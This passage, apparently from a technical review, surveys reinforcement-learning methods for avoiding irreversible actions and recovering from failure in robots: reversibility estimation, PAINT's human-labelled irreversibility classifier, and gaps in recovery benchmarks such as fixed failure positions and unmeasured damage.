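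In a test of the method, a simulated Mars rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that run, it gained more than twice as much information about the terrain when it had to keep a 98% chance of returning, and about 11 times as much when it had to keep a 70% chance. These figures appear to come from one run each, but the explanation is convincing, since a rover stuck in a crater can't explore anything else.

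### Learning which actions are reversible

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs an explicit set of beliefs about how the environment works, which a walking robot usually lacks. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility from experience instead. It defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state where the agent took it. The researchers can't calculate this probability directly, so they train a network on a simpler problem.

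1. The method draws pairs of observations from the agent's recorded runs, no more than a set number of steps apart.
2. It shuffles each pair, and the network learns to predict which observation came first.
3. If the network is very confident about the order, the method treats the change from one to the other as irreversible.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains reversibility with the example of a glass and a rubber ball. A glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, but a ball can bounce back up, so either of its positions can come first.

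The researchers use the estimate either to subtract a penalty from the reward for irreversible actions, or to reject those actions and draw again from the policy until it proposes a reversible one. They tested rejection on Cartpole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. An agent that chose its actions at random, with the irreversible ones rejected, reached the maximum of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The network had learned from random runs that averaged only 20 steps. Rejection worked this well only with a suitable threshold.

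A complete ban on irreversible actions can make a task impossible. Ferret estimates that about half of the levels in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, require at least one irreversible move. An agent penalized for irreversible moves still solved virtually all of them, because it could accept the penalty when a move was worth it.

This estimate could be badly wrong for a fallen robot. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the network's estimate, if accurate, is at least half the probability that the current policy will return. An estimate of 2% therefore means at most a 4% chance of return under that policy, but a different policy might return easily. If a robot has never learned to get up, standing always comes before lying on the floor in its experience, so falling would look as irreversible as breaking a glass. Getting up can also look irreversible if the robot never falls again,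 and a penalty for irreversible actions would then discourage recovery.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) criticise the approach for depending on the agent's own habits and for using a single threshold everywhere. They count how often the agent gets back to a state within K steps, which is simpler but still depends on the current policy. Their method also returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out badly, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot halfway down a staircase. The method cut falls by more than 99.8% in a small grid world with a cliff, and tests with parts of it removed showed that the undo step was essential.

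People can often judge better than the robot whether it is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that learns from such judgements. If a robot arm pushes an object off a table, every later state in that run is irreversible until someone puts the object back. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. About 14 answers are enough to label 10,000 steps.

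PAINT trains a classifier on these labels. The robot receives a penalty for entering states that the classifier predicts are irreversible, and it asks for help if it enters one. On difficult object-handling tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. A similar classifier could determine whether a fallen robot should start retraining or call someone, but its training data would have to include comparable accidents.

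### What the tests leave out

The experiments in SeRO and LaMOuR use one kind of failed position per robot. In LaMOuR, for instance, the chair always starts on the floor, so the experiments don't show how the robot would act if the chair were leaning against a wall.

Positions that a designer chooses may also differ from those a robot gets into by itself. Daneshmand and colleagues tested Ant's recovery policy with the robot face up, but they acknowledge that it can also end up face down during learning. CARE's benchmark handles this better because Xiao and colleagues base its failures on errors that ordinary policies made. They also vary the objects, lighting and table, and give every method the same starting states.

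Another weakness is that the rule for ending training episodes defines which states are unfamiliar. LaMOuR sets a 1-metre limit for the height of the humanoid's torso, so it treats a height of 0.99 metres as no more familiar than lying on the floor. Such a rule can also count an upright posture as familiar when the robot has never been in it, as in Lan and colleagues' handovers.

The scores also don't measure damage. Kim and colleagues' learning curves include only the reward earned in familiar states, so a robot that gets up gently scores no better than one that takes just as long but slams its legs into the floor. The curves don't include parts broken during practice either.

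Graded tests would at least show how performance changes with unfamiliarity. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate artificial control tasks in which every number in the state stays between 0 and 1 during training. They then test the agent in five bands outside that range. A state's level of unfamiliarity is

E(s) = 2 · maxᵢ |sᵢ − 0.5| − 1.

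For example, if the most extreme number in a state is 1.25, then E is 0.5 and the state falls in the third band (0.4 to 0.6). The best action is known for every state, so Pleiss and colleagues can measure exactly how far the agent's choice is from it.

Across all the experiments, which used SAC and two other algorithms, performance was on average 1.38% lower in the nearest band than in familiar states and 5.10% lower in the farthest. The 5.10% drop is more serious than it looks, because an agent that always chooses the middle of each action's range already scores about 0.75 out of 1. Agents that did better in familiar states also tended to lose more performance outside them.

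These environments can't test recovery as they stand. Their rule for calculating the next state always gives numbers between 0 and 1, so the agent returns to the familiar range after one step, whatever action it takes. The tasks also have no sudden changes, such as a robot falling over.

Graded bands would be easy to apply to Ant. Researchers could start the robot at tilts between upright and upside down, including angles it never practised during retraining. For each angle, they could report how often it got up, how long it took and how hard it hit the floor.
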